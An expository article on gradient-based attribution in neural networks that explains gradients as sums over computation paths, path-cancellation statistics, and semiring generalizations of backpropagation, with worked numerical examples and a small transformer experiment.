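# Gradient attribution as a sum over computation paths

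## How a gradient breaks up into paths

Feature attribution methods explain what a neural network does with a particular input by scoring how much each part of the input matters to the output. The parts may be the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence, and the output may be the network's score for the label "cat" or for one candidate next word. Many of these methods use the gradient, the list of derivatives of the output with respect to each number in the input.

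A network computes its output in many small steps, and an input usually affects the output by several routes through those steps. The derivative of the output with respect to that input is exactly the sum of the routes' contributions. Attribution methods usually give only the sum, and the same sum can come from one dominant route or from large contributions of opposite sign that nearly cancel.

### Derivatives as attribution scores

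If f is the function that a network computes and x is one of its inputs, moving x by a small amount ε changes the output by roughly f′(x) · ε, with an error that shrinks faster than ε. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability*, therefore read the gradient counterfactually, as a linear estimate of how much the output would change if the input moved slightly in a given direction. The further the derivative is from zero, whether positive or negative, the more a small change to the input affects the output. The estimate may not hold for large changes, because the slope can be different further from x.

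Researchers turn the derivative into a score in several ways. Saliency maps, an early method for image classifiers, use its absolute value. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) leaves saliency maps out of its comparison of methods because the absolute value doesn't show whether a pixel counts for or against a label. Another common score multiplies the derivative by the value of the input. Ancona and colleagues explain how this differs from the derivative alone with a model that predicts capital from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10 regardless of how much is invested. Multiplying each derivative by the sum invested gives the amount that investment contributes to the final capital.

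Researchers still use these methods on large language models. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) treats input times gradient as a first-order estimate of the effect of changing the input, and notes that researchers who study the internals of language models rediscovered the method and renamed it attribution patching. Attribution patching uses one gradient to estimate how the output would change if an internal component's activation were replaced with its value from another input. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods for language models, describes gradients as a quick way to narrow down the candidates before running slower experiments that intervene on the network itself.

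A language model represents each token (a word or a piece of a word) as a vector, so each token has a vector of derivatives. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) measures a token's influence by the length of its derivative vector. This length equals the largest shift in some chosen property of the prediction that a perturbation of a fixed small size could cause, and one backward pass through the network computes it for every token. Taking the length doesn't recover the separate routes, because each derivative has already added them up. Multiplying by the input doesn't recover them either, since it also happens after the sum and scales every route from that input by the same factor.

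### Drawing the calculation as a graph

To see the routes, one has to write the calculation out step by step. Du and colleagues use the function f(x, y) = e^x + (x − y)y as their illustration. It takes four steps:

- a = e^x
- b = x − y
- c = b · y
- f = a + c

A computation graph has one node for each input and each step, and an edge from one node to another wherever the first feeds directly into the second. In this graph, x feeds a and b, y feeds b and c, b feeds c, and both a and c feed f, which makes seven edges. The edges never form a cycle, because no step can use a result that depends on its own output.

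Each edge carries a local derivative, the derivative of a step's result with respect to one of its direct inputs, with the other direct inputs held fixed. At x = 2 and y = 1, the values are a ≈ 7.39, b = 1, c = 1 and f ≈ 8.39. The edge from x to a carries e² ≈ 7.39, the edge from x to b carries 1, and the edge from y to b carries −1. For the multiplication c = b · y, the edge from b carries y, which is 1, and the edge from y carries b, also 1. The local derivative on the edge from y to c ignores b's dependence on y because that dependence has its own edge. Both edges into f carry 1, since f is a sum.

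A path is a chain of edges from an input to the output, and its path contribution is the product of the local derivatives along it. The example has four paths.

| Path | Local derivatives | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| x → a → f | 7.39 × 1 | 7.39 |
| x → b → c → f | 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 |
| y → c → f | 1 × 1 | 1 |
| y → b → c → f | −1 × 1 × 1 | −1 |

The two paths from x sum to 8.39 and the two from y sum to 0. These sums match the derivatives from ordinary calculus. The derivative of f with respect to x is e^x + y, which is 8.39 at this point, and the derivative with respect to y is x − 2y, which is 0. A gradient-based method therefore gives y a score of zero, although y enters the calculation twice. The zero is correct for tiny changes in y, since raising y from 1 to 1.1 lowers f by only 0.01.

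### Bauer's formula

The agreement holds in general. Number the nodes so that every edge runs from a lower number to a higher one, with the output v_N last. Then for any node v_i,

$$\frac{dv_N}{dv_i} \;=\; \sum_{p \,\in\, \mathcal{P}(i,N)} \;\; \prod_{(j \to k) \,\in\, p} \frac{\partial v_k}{\partial v_j}$$

where P(i, N) is the set of all paths from node i to the output. The left side is the ordinary derivative, or aggregate gradient. The right side multiplies local derivatives along each path and then adds up the products, signs included. Oktay, McGreivy and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Automatic Differentiation*, credit the formula to Friedrich L. Bauer, who published it in 1974 in an article about rounding error.

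The chain rule supplies the proof. Take any node v_i other than the output and move its value by a small ε. Each node k that v_i feeds directly moves by ε times the local derivative on the edge from i to k. Each of those movements then affects the output, and to first order the effects add:

$$\frac{dv_N}{dv_i} \;=\; \sum_{k \,:\, i \to k} \frac{\partial v_k}{\partial v_i} \cdot \frac{dv_N}{dv_k}$$

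(Where one of these nodes also feeds another, as b feeds c in the example, we count the indirect movement under the first.) We can then expand every dv_N/dv_k on the right by the same rule, and keep expanding the terms that result. Because the graph has no cycles, each expansion eventually stops, either at the output, whose derivative with respect to itself is 1, or at a node that feeds nothing, which contributes 0. Multiplying out the brackets leaves exactly one product for each path from i to N, because every path leaves i along exactly one first edge and continues as a path from the node at the other end.

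Edelman, Akyürek and Wang (2023), in *Backpropagation through Back Substitution with a Backslash*, reach the same result through linear algebra, and regard the chain-rule explanation as baggage. They put the local derivatives into a matrix A, with the weight of the edge from node i to node j in row i and column j. Squaring A gives, in the same position, the sum of the contributions of all two-edge paths from i to j. Cubing it does the same for three-edge paths. In a graph of n nodes without cycles no path has more than n − 1 edges, so the sum

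$$I + A + A^2 + \dots + A^{n-1} = (I - A)^{-1}$$

contains the total over paths of every length. In the example, the entry for y and f is 1 in A² and −1 in A³, and it becomes 0 only when one adds the powers.

In an ordinary layered network, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the neurons before it and passes the result through a nonlinear function. The local derivative between two connected neurons is therefore the weight times the slope of that function, and a path contributes the product of all its weights and slopes, as Ancona and colleagues write it. Many networks use the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope is 1 where the neuron is active and 0 where it is not, so every path through an inactive neuron contributes zero. Ancona and colleagues also prove that two attribution methods that do not use the true gradient,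 DeepLIFT and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, compute the same sum over paths with a different quantity in place of each slope.

### Adding all the paths without listing them

Using Bauer's formula directly means listing every path. Griewank (2012) explains in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* that the work typically grows exponentially with the depth of the graph. Paths share edges, and a direct calculation repeats the multiplications along the shared stretches for each path. In Griewank's example, a graph with two inputs and three operations, computing both derivatives path by path takes seven multiplications. Working backwards from the output and reusing intermediate results takes four, not counting multiplications by 1.

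That backward procedure is backpropagation, the algorithm that trains nearly all neural networks. It stores one number per node, the derivative of the output with respect to that node. It starts with 1 at the output and visits the nodes in reverse order. At each node it multiplies the number stored at each successor by the local derivative on the connecting edge, adds the products, and stores the result. For f(x, y) it stores 1 at f, then 1 at c and 1 at a. At b it stores 1 × 1 = 1. At x it adds 7.39 from a and 1 from b, and at y it adds 1 from c and −1 from b. The procedure uses each of the seven edges once.

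Computer scientists call this kind of method dynamic programming because it solves each smaller problem once and reuses the answer. It works here because multiplication distributes over addition, so a common factor can be taken out of a sum. The method also works in the other direction. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) presents Bauer's formula alongside a recursion that groups paths by their last edge and works forward from the input. This forward accumulation suits a calculation with few inputs and many outputs. Attribution has one output score and thousands of inputs, and a single backward pass covers all of them. Griewank reports a rule of thumb from the optimization researcher Phil Wolfe that computing a function together with its gradient usually takes about 1.5 times as much computation as the function alone, however many inputs there are.

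Linnainmaa (1976) published an early version of the algorithm in *Taylor Expansion of the Accumulated Rounding Error*. Linnainmaa wanted to know how much each small rounding error in a long computation affects the final result, which is similar to measuring the effect of each input in feature attribution. The algorithm reads the record of the computation in reverse and adds each node's share to its operands. It is recognizably the one used today.

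A small graph shows what the saving costs. Suppose that a start node s reaches a middle node m by two routes whose local derivatives multiply to 3 and 1, and that m reaches the end node t by two routes worth 2 and −1. There are four paths from s to t:

- 3 × 2 = 6
- 3 × (−1) = −3
- 1 × 2 = 2
- 1 × (−1) = −1

The four path products sum to 4, but backpropagation never computes them individually. Working backward from t, it adds the values of the two later routes and stores 2 − 1 = 1 at m. It then multiplies that 1 by the value of each earlier route and adds the results to get 3 + 1 = 4 at s. This total is correct, but the sum at m discards the information about individual paths. If the later routes had values of 100 and −99 instead of 2 and −1, backpropagation would still store 1 at m and 4 at s, even though the four paths would contribute 300, −297, 100 and −99. The two graphs therefore can't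 be distinguished from the values stored at m and s. Recovering more information would require storing something other than the plain sum at m, which is possible if addition and multiplication are replaced with another pair of operations that obeys the same distributive rule.

Listing every path quickly becomes impractical as a graph grows. Suppose a graph is a chain of n stages, with two routes through each stage. Each route passes through one node of its own, so it has two edges, and the n stages have 4n edges in total. A path can take either route at each stage, whichever routes it took before, so there are 2ⁿ paths. A graph with 40 stages has 160 edges and more than a trillion paths.

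The number of paths grows even faster with layers of neurons. *Differentiable Programming for Computational Plasma Physics* (2024) works through a calculation in which one input passes through three layers, containing d₁, d₂ and d₃ numbers, to one output. Every number in a layer feeds every number in the next, so there are d₁ · d₂ · d₃ paths. With a thousand numbers in each layer, there are a billion paths but only about two million edges.

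Sampling paths at random does not solve the problem. To save memory during training, Oktay and colleagues estimated gradients from randomly chosen parts of the graph. The sampling error grew exponentially with depth in densely connected layers, though it does not grow with depth in graphs made of a few separate paths. Their first estimates for neural networks were so noisy that training failed to converge, and they got usable ones only after designing the sampling for particular kinds of network.

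Drawing a coarser graph shortens the list of paths. Programmers usually treat a whole layer as a single node that holds a vector, so the local derivative on each edge becomes a matrix. Bauer's formula still holds, with matrix products in place of ordinary ones. Oktay and colleagues point out that a single path through such a graph stands for many paths through individual numbers. If an input passes through three vectors in sequence, each holding three numbers, before reaching the output, the coarse graph has one path and the fine graph has 27. A path through individual numbers is a neuron-level path, and a path through whole vectors or components is a node-level path. The contribution of a node-level path is a sum over neuron-level paths, so it can hide contributions that cancel each other. Both graphs give the same total derivative.

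### Integrated gradients and its different "path"

The word "path" has a second meaning in the attribution literature that is easy to confuse with the first. It comes from integrated gradients, a method that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed to fix a weakness of the plain gradient. The paper's example is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, f rises from 0 to 1, reaching 1 at x = 1 and staying flat afterwards. The derivative at x = 2 is therefore zero, so the gradient attributes none of the change to x, even though x alone produced it.

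Integrated gradients needs a baseline, an input x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as an all-black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each feature's average by the distance that feature has moved:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) \;=\; (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

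In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average slope, ½, by the distance, 2, gives x a score of 1. The scores of all features always add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

Integrated gradients follows a line from the baseline to the input. The line is one kind of path, and the wider family of methods that follow some path between the two are called "path methods". Such a path is a series of different inputs to the network, whereas a path through the computation graph is a chain of steps inside the network for one input. At every point on the line, the gradient is a sum over all the graph paths, so integrated gradients averages many such sums and never separates their terms.

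Suppose we apply integrated gradients to f(x, y) = e^x + (x − y)y, with (0, 0) as the baseline and (2, 1) as the input. Let b = x − y and c = by. At a fraction α of the way along the line from the baseline to the input, x = 2α and y = α. The path from y straight to c contributes α there, and the path from y through b contributes −α. The two cancel at every point on the line, so integrated gradients gives y a score of zero, as the plain gradient did. Integrated gradients corrects for slopes that change between the baseline and the input, but averaging over inputs need not expose paths that cancel inside the network.

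### The parts of a transformer

Much of the work on paths concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer holds one vector for each token and updates these vectors in a stack of layers. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's vector. It compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens it can attend to and gives more weight to tokens whose keys match better. It then adds up the values in proportion to these weights. Queries and keys thus determine where a token's new information comes from, and values are the information that the layer copies across. A skip connection adds the layer's unchanged input to its output.

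A token's vector therefore has four ways forward at every attention layer: the query, the key, the value and the skip connection. Du and colleagues treat this split as the main branching point of the graph. The skip connection is an edge that passes each number on with a local derivative of 1.

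## What the total cannot show

Many different sets of path contributions add up to the same derivative. Take three networks, each with one input x, one output and four intermediate nodes, where each path from x to the output runs through a node of its own:

- The single-path network computes 8x through one node and nothing through the others, so its path contributions are {8, 0, 0, 0}.
- The evenly split network computes 2x through each node, which gives {2, 2, 2, 2}.
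- The cancelling network computes 108x through one node and −100x through another, which gives {108, −100, 0, 0}.

All three networks output 8x. The derivative is therefore 8 for every x, and a gradient-based method gives x the same score in each network.

### Describing a set of contributions

Write g_p for the contribution of path p. The absolute total Z adds the sizes of the contributions and ignores their signs, and the cancellation ratio divides the size of the ordinary derivative by Z:

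$$Z = \sum_p |g_p| \qquad\qquad \text{cancellation ratio} = \frac{\left|\sum_p g_p\right|}{Z}$$

The ratio is 1 when all contributions have the same sign and 0 when they cancel completely. Dividing the largest |g_p| by Z gives the strongest path's share, where "strongest" means largest in absolute value. Path entropy treats each path's share of Z as a probability:

$$H = -\sum_p \frac{|g_p|}{Z}\,\ln\frac{|g_p|}{Z}$$

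Du and colleagues define Z and path entropy in this way, and compute both in time proportional to the number of edges. The exponential of the entropy, e^H, is easier to interpret than the entropy itself. It is the effective number of paths, meaning the number of equally strong paths that would have the same entropy. Ecologists use the same conversion to express a habitat's diversity as an effective number of species.

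For the cancelling network, Z is 108 + 100 = 208 and the cancellation ratio is 8/208, or 0.038. The two active paths have shares of 0.519 and 0.481, so the entropy is −0.519 ln 0.519 − 0.481 ln 0.481 = 0.692, and e^0.692 is almost exactly 2.

| | {8, 0, 0, 0} | {2, 2, 2, 2} | {108, −100, 0, 0} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate gradient | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Absolute total Z | 8 | 8 | 208 |
| Cancellation ratio | 1 | 1 | 0.038 |
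| Strongest path's share of Z | 100% | 25% | 52% |
| Path entropy | 0 | 1.386 | 0.692 |
| Effective number of paths | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |

No single row is enough to compare the three networks. Z and the cancellation ratio identify the cancelling network, but each has the same value for the other two. Z must also be read alongside the derivative, because a large Z may only mean that the derivative is large.

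The strongest path's share shows whether one path dominates, but not how the remaining influence is divided among the other paths. The sets {4, 4, 0, 0} and {4, 1, 1, 1, 1} both sum to 8 and both have a strongest share of 50%, yet their effective numbers of paths are 2 and 4. The effective number doesn't determine the strongest share either. It is exactly 4 for both {4, 1, 1, 1, 1} and {2, 2, 2, 2}, although the strongest share is 50% in the first set and 25% in the second.

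Entropy and the strongest share do not depend on sign. If the −100 in the cancelling network became +100, the derivative would rise from 8 to 208, but Z, the strongest share and the entropy would stay the same.

Researchers often use unsigned totals like Z. *Hidden Synergy* (2024) uses the 1-path-norm, which multiplies the weights along each path through a network and adds up the absolute values of the products. This sum is an upper bound on how fast the output can change at any input, because cancellation between paths can only make the true rate smaller. Unlike Z, the norm leaves out the slopes of the nonlinear functions, so it describes the network as a whole rather than its behavior at one input.

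*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) uses an unsigned path sum to simplify graphs of a language model's computation on a single prompt. The researchers take the absolute value of every edge, rescale the edges so that those entering each node sum to 1, multiply the edges along each path to the output, and add the products. Keeping the nodes with about 80% of this influence typically makes the graph ten times smaller. Two inputs of 108 and −100 to the same node would get 52% and 48% of its influence, even though their net effect is 8. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of deleting the first feature. This comparison used only the sizes of the effects, so the correlation doesn't show whether the graph gets their directions right.

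Ignoring the sign of attribution scores can cause problems when researchers select parts of a network. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, studied how to choose the edges of a circuit, a small part of a model's computation graph that should reproduce its behavior on one task. They report that choosing edges only by the size of their scores often gives circuits that misrepresent the model, and they propose reserving a fraction of the places for edges with positive scores. On their validation data, this change alone brought the circuit closer to the full model in three of six combinations of model and task and made it worse in the other three, so the results don't establish one best way to use sign.

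### What happens when a path is removed

The differences between the three networks matter when something inside them changes. Suppose we hold one intermediate node at its current value while x varies. A small change in x can no longer reach the output through that node. The other local derivatives don't change, so the new derivative is the old one minus the contribution of the blocked path.

| Path removed | {8, 0, 0, 0} | {2, 2, 2, 2} | {108, −100, 0, 0} |
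|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Strongest | 0 | 6 | −100 |
| Second strongest | 8 | 6 | 108 |

The derivative's original value of 8 does not show how blocking one node will change it. Blocking a node can leave the derivative unchanged, reduce it by a quarter, reduce it to zero, reverse its sign or make it more than thirteen times as large.

Two separate properties produce these differences. Concentration, the extent to which a few paths hold most of Z, determines how much of Z removing one path can take away. Cancellation, the extent to which positive and negative contributions offset each other, determines whether removing paths can increase the derivative or reverse its sign. If S is the derivative, the positive contributions add up to (Z + S)/2 and the negative ones to −(Z − S)/2. The new derivative must lie between these two sums, whichever paths we remove. The range is 0 to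 8 for the single-path and evenly split networks, and −100 to 108 for the cancelling one.

A network can have cancellation without much concentration. The contributions {54, 54, −50, −50} also sum to 8 and have the same Z and cancellation ratio as the cancelling network, but the effective number of paths is almost 4. Removing one path changes the derivative to −46 or 58, a smaller change than in the cancelling network.

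The two properties constrain each other at the extremes. If the strongest path has a share s greater than one half, the other paths can't fully offset it, and the cancellation ratio is at least 2s − 1. If a path has 90% of Z, for example, the ratio is at least 0.8. Complete cancellation is therefore possible only if no path has more than half of Z. In the earlier example f(x, y) = e^x + (x − y)y, the two paths from y contribute 1 and −1, so each has exactly half of Z and the ratio is 0.

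### Does the missing information matter?

Du and colleagues argue that the gradient falls short as a tool for interpretation because it leaves out the structure of the paths, including whether a few of them dominate. The three networks show that the gradient does leave this out, but whether that is a shortcoming depends on the question being asked.

The total is enough to predict how a small change in the input affects the output. Moving x by ε changes the output by 8ε in each network, and knowing every path contribution would not improve that prediction. Cancellation doesn't make the prediction less accurate, because the cancelling network computes exactly 8x, so its gradient gives the effect of a change of any size.

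In a nonlinear network, the gradient mispredicts the effects of larger changes because of curvature, which a list of path contributions at one input doesn't measure. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) studies such errors in attribution patching and adds a correction based on the second derivative of the output. For neurons in Pythia-410M, a small language model, the correction reduced the average error from 35.2% to 11.7% without separating any paths.

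Zhang and Wang also analyze how correcting only some components affects the summed estimate. They apply a ratio with the same form as the cancellation ratio to the omitted corrections. If these have opposite signs, they partly cancel, which helps someone who wants only the total because omitting them then adds less error to the sum.

Implementation invariance, which Sundararajan and colleagues require of attribution methods, supports the case for the total. It requires that two networks receive the same attributions if they give the same output for every input. Depending on where it starts, training may reach either of two sets of weights that compute the same function, and they consider it undesirable for the explanation to depend on which one it reaches. The gradient satisfies this requirement, but path entropy, Z and the strongest share violate it, since they differ between three networks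 that each compute 8x.

Path statistics can differ between networks that compute the same function, which is a good reason not to use them as scores for how much an input matters to that function. They can still be used to study how a particular network computes the function, because that kind of study looks for the internal differences that implementation invariance excludes by design.

### Questions that depend on the route

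The ordinary gradient is enough to find which pixels a classifier's score is most sensitive to, or which small change to an image would raise the score fastest. Answering other questions requires information from inside the network.

One is which component carries the effect. For a node v between x and the output f, the contributions of all paths through v add up to

$$\frac{dv}{dx}\cdot\frac{df}{dv}$$

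The total over all paths through a component v is dv/dx times df/dv. Both factors are ordinary derivatives, so we can compute this total without listing the paths. Subtracting it from df/dx gives the derivative with v held fixed. However, like the full gradient, the total through v can hide whether a few paths contribute most of it and whether large contributions cancel.

The total also cannot show what would happen if a component failed or someone edited it. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's position and returns its color. Users of an image-breeding website evolved one by repeatedly choosing the pictures they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained the other, which has the same layered architecture, by gradient descent to reproduce the evolved network's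 picture.

The pictures looked identical, but the networks responded very differently to changes in single weights. In the evolved network, these changes usually kept the skull symmetric, and some controlled one recognizable feature, such as the height of the mouth. In the trained network, they distorted the skull. Input gradients could not reveal such a difference between two networks that compute exactly the same function, because their gradients are the same at every input. The experiment shows that the effect of changing a weight depends on the network's internal structure. However, Kumar and colleagues did not calculate path contributions, so it does not show that path statistics would have predicted the results.

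The total gradient also cannot show whether a network uses two inputs in the same way, because equal totals can come through different nodes. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) considers a defender who has a trained network and trusted examples on which it behaves normally. The defender must decide whether the output for a new input comes from the usual internal mechanisms. The proposed method compares how two examples depend on the network's parameters, so internal evidence other than path contributions could also help.

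Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, found that an input can control an output through unexpected internal computation. A common test of attribution adds an image's pixels back in order of their scores and measures how quickly the original prediction returns. Zhang and McMillan searched directly for pixel orders that did well on this test in image classifiers. In convolutional networks, these orders still scored well after the researchers disabled the internal channels that supported the prediction on the original image. The pixels did affect the output, but the test could not show that they did so through the network's original computation.

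### Why absolute values of the gradient come too late

Taking the absolute value of the gradient does not undo the cancellation, because the gradient is already the sum over paths. The final derivative is 8 in all three networks, so any formula that uses only that derivative must return the same result for each.

The length of a gradient vector has the same limitation. Derivatives of 3 and −3 don't cancel in the length, which is about 4.24, but the length can't show whether the 3 came from one path or from two paths that contributed 103 and −100.

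Recovering Z requires taking absolute values before adding. The absolute value of a product equals the product of the absolute values, so we can replace each local derivative with its absolute value and run backpropagation as usual. In the earlier graph, the two routes from s to m had values 3 and 1, and the two routes from m to t had values 2 and −1. The modified procedure stores 2 + 1 = 3 at m and 3 × 3 + 1 × 3 = 12 at s. If the routes from m to t instead have values 100 and −99, it stores 199 at m and 796 at s. Ordinary backpropagation gives 4 at s in both cases, so the cancellation ratios are 4/12 = 0.33 and 4/796 = 0.005.

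Corrections for cancellation in real models also have to act during the backward pass. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes how opposing effects inside attention can make the gradient of an influential attention score almost vanish. Taking the absolute value afterward doesn't help, because the result is still near zero. Their method instead changes how the gradient passes through the attention calculation. *AtP* (2024) addresses cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effects through later layers. It sets the gradient to zero at one of those later layers, which removes some of the indirect contributions before backpropagation adds them to the direct one.

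## Finding the strongest path

Backpropagation returns a total because it adds wherever paths meet. If it kept only the largest value at those points, it would return the contribution of a single path and would still use each edge the same number of times. Du and colleagues treat this change as one case of a general method, which keeps backpropagation's order of computation but replaces addition and multiplication with any two operations that obey the same few rules.

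### Semirings and generalized backpropagation

A semiring is a set of values with two such operations, written ⊕ and ⊗. Mathematicians call them addition and multiplication even when they are something else. Four conditions have to hold:

- The order and grouping of the terms in ⊕ make no difference, and adding a special value 0̄ changes nothing.
- The grouping of the factors in ⊗ makes no difference, and multiplying by a special value 1̄ changes nothing.
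- Multiplication distributes over addition, so a ⊗ (b ⊕ c) = (a ⊗ b) ⊕ (a ⊗ c), and the same holds with a on the right.
- Anything multiplied by 0̄ gives 0̄.

Ordinary numbers with addition and multiplication meet these conditions, with 0 and 1 as the special values. The conditions don't require subtraction or division, so they also allow operations that can't be undone, such as taking the larger of two numbers.

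With the new operations in place, Bauer's formula becomes

$$\bigoplus_{p \,\in\, \mathcal{P}(i,N)} \;\; \bigotimes_{(j \to k) \,\in\, p} \frac{\partial v_k}{\partial v_j}$$

and the algorithm that computes it has four steps:

1. Run the network forward and work out the local derivative on every edge.
2. Store 1̄ at the output and 0̄ at every other node.
3. Visit the nodes in reverse order, starting at the output. At each node v, take each of its direct inputs u in turn, ⊗-multiply the local derivative on the edge from u to v by the value stored at v, and ⊕-add the product to the value stored at u.
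4. Read off the values stored at the inputs.

The algorithm visits the nodes in reverse order, so it reaches v only after it has visited every node that v feeds. The value at v is therefore complete before the algorithm passes it on. Because of the distributive rule, the algorithm can pass on one combined value instead of every path's value.

With plus and times, this is ordinary backpropagation. Other operations or edge labels compute other quantities. For example, keeping plus and times but labeling every edge 1 counts the paths from each input to the output, which gives 2 for both x and y in f(x, y) = e^x + (x − y)y. Any semiring requires one ⊗ and one ⊕ per edge, so the running time stays proportional to the number of edges if each operation takes constant time.

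A token's vector occupies many input nodes, one for each coordinate. Du and colleagues combine the values at these nodes with ⊕, which is equivalent to adding a node that feeds all of them through edges labeled 1̄. With plus and times, this sums the derivatives with respect to the token's coordinates, so derivatives with opposite signs can cancel. With max in place of plus, it picks the strongest path that starts from any of the coordinates.

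### Replacing plus with max

The algorithm finds the path with the largest contribution when ⊕ takes the larger of two values and ⊗ is ordinary multiplication. In the example f(x, y) at x = 2 and y = 1, it stores 1 at f and then 1 at a, b and c. The two edges leaving x give 7.39 × 1 and 1 × 1, and the algorithm keeps 7.39. At y, the values are 1 through c and −1 through b, and it keeps 1. Ordinary backpropagation adds 1 and −1 and stores 0 at y.

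The value 7.39 alone doesn't identify the path, so the algorithm also stores a pointer at each node to the next node along the selected edge. The pointer at x leads to a, and the pointer at a leads to f. Following the pointers takes one step per edge of the path, so it adds little computation. *Automating the Analysis and Improvement of Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2026) describes the same bookkeeping as a general extension to semirings that compute a minimum or maximum.

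*Analyzing Neural Networks with Gradient Tracing*, an earlier set of slides by DuSell, proposed nearly the same procedure to find which components of a network do most to help it learn. DuSell's version compares absolute values and keeps pointers. DuSell likens it to the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the single most probable sequence of hidden states behind a series of observations. Gradient tracing differs from backpropagation in the same way that the Viterbi algorithm differs from the forward algorithm, which adds up the probabilities of all sequences.

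### Why negative derivatives cause trouble

Multiplication distributes over max only if the multiplier is not negative. Multiplying by a negative number reverses the order of the values, so the largest becomes the smallest. For instance, −1 × max(2, 3) is −3, whereas max(−1 × 2, −1 × 3) is −2. The argument for keeping only one value at each node relies on the distributive rule, so it fails when multipliers can be negative.

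The two-stage graph shows the consequence. Keep the two routes from m to t at 2 and −1, but let the routes from s to m be worth 3 and −7. The four paths now contribute

- 3 × 2 = 6
- 3 × (−1) = −3
- −7 × 2 = −14
- −7 × (−1) = 7

The largest contribution is 7. Working backward from t, the algorithm keeps max(2, −1) = 2 at m. At s it compares 3 × 2 = 6 with −7 × 2 = −14 and returns 6. It misses the path worth −7 × (−1) = 7 because it dropped the −1 at m. The error would be worse if the route worth −7 were the only one from s to m. The algorithm would then return −14, the smallest contribution, instead of 7.

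In their main text, Du and colleagues define the max-product semiring over all real numbers together with plus and minus infinity, but this isn't strictly a semiring. The distributive rule fails, and so does the rule that 0̄ times anything is 0̄, because 0̄ is −∞ here and −∞ times a negative number is +∞. Other definitions avoid the problem by excluding negative numbers. *Automating the Analysis and Improvement of Dynamic Programming Algorithms* uses the numbers from 0 to 1, which suits probabilities. Maene and De Raedt (2025), in *The Gradient of Algebraic Model Counting*, use non-negative numbers. Feature attribution needs a different fix because local derivatives in a neural network are often negative.

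One fix is to replace every local derivative with its absolute value first, as when computing Z. All the numbers are then non-negative, so the distributive rule holds. In the example, the algorithm stores 2 at m and 7 × 2 = 14 at s, and its pointers lead to the path that contributes −14. This method finds the path with the largest effect in either direction. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023) use it in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* and warn that the path it finds may have the lowest signed contribution instead of the highest. They want positive paths, so they keep searching through the next-largest absolute values until they have enough of them.

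The other fix is to store both the largest and the smallest value at each node. Each local derivative multiplies both values, and a negative one also turns the largest into the smallest and vice versa. At m, the two values are 2 and −1. The route worth 3 turns them into 6 and −3. The route worth −7 turns −1 into the maximum, 7, and 2 into the minimum, −14. Node s then stores the larger maximum, 7, and the smaller minimum, −14.

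| Procedure | Stored at m | Stored at s | Path found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus and times | 1 | −4 | None; −4 is the sum of all four |
| Max and times | 2 | 6 | 3, then 2 |
| Max and times on absolute values | 2 | 14 | −7, then 2 |
| Maximum and minimum together | 2 and −1 | 7 and −14 | −7, then −1 for the maximum; −7, then 2 for the minimum |

Storing both the maximum and the minimum also lets us find the path with the largest absolute contribution, because that path must be one of the two. This takes two comparisons per edge instead of one, so the running time remains linear.

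The minimum and maximum together form an interval. Here, the sum of two intervals is the smallest interval that covers both, and their product is the smallest interval that contains every product of a number from one and a number from the other. For example, multiplying [−1, 2] by −7 gives [−14, 7]. These two operations satisfy the distributive rule, so generalized backpropagation works with intervals where it failed with single numbers.

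The implementation in Du and colleagues' appendix uses this second repair, although their main text gives the flawed definition and doesn't mention the problem. The implementation adds four fields to each node: the most positive value, the most negative value, and a pointer for each. A negative local derivative swaps the two values, as above.

The better repair depends on the input. When a pixel gets brighter, a positive path raises the output and a negative path lowers it, so the sign is meaningful. A single coordinate of a word's vector usually has no such natural direction. Flipping the sign of the coordinate and of every weight that multiplies it would leave the network's output unchanged, but every path from that coordinate would change sign, and the most positive path would become the most negative. Absolute values are therefore safer for word vectors. Du and colleagues define their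 "top gradient path" by signed value and mention absolute values as a variant.

### A task with an expected answer

Du and colleagues tested whether the strongest paths pass through the components that matter, using a task where they could say in advance which components those should be. They trained a small transformer to decide whether the first number in a sequence of ten appears again later. For example, 1, 4, 6, 1 is true and 3, 4, 6, 2 is false. The first number recurs at most once, so a true answer depends on a single later token. They generated 10,000 sequences from a vocabulary of 20 numbers. The model had one layer, two attention heads (copies of the attention calculation that run in parallel) and vectors of 16 numbers, and it reached 100% accuracy on validation data.

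The task requires comparing the first token with all the others, and attention compares tokens through queries and keys. The researchers therefore expected the strongest paths from the first token to run through its query and those from the other tokens to run through their keys, with an especially large value at the key of the repeated token. They examined each path only where the token's vector splits into the query, key, value and skip connection.

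The results matched all of these expectations. The largest value for any token was at the key of the repeated token. Du and colleagues call this strong evidence that the strongest path reflects how important a component is.

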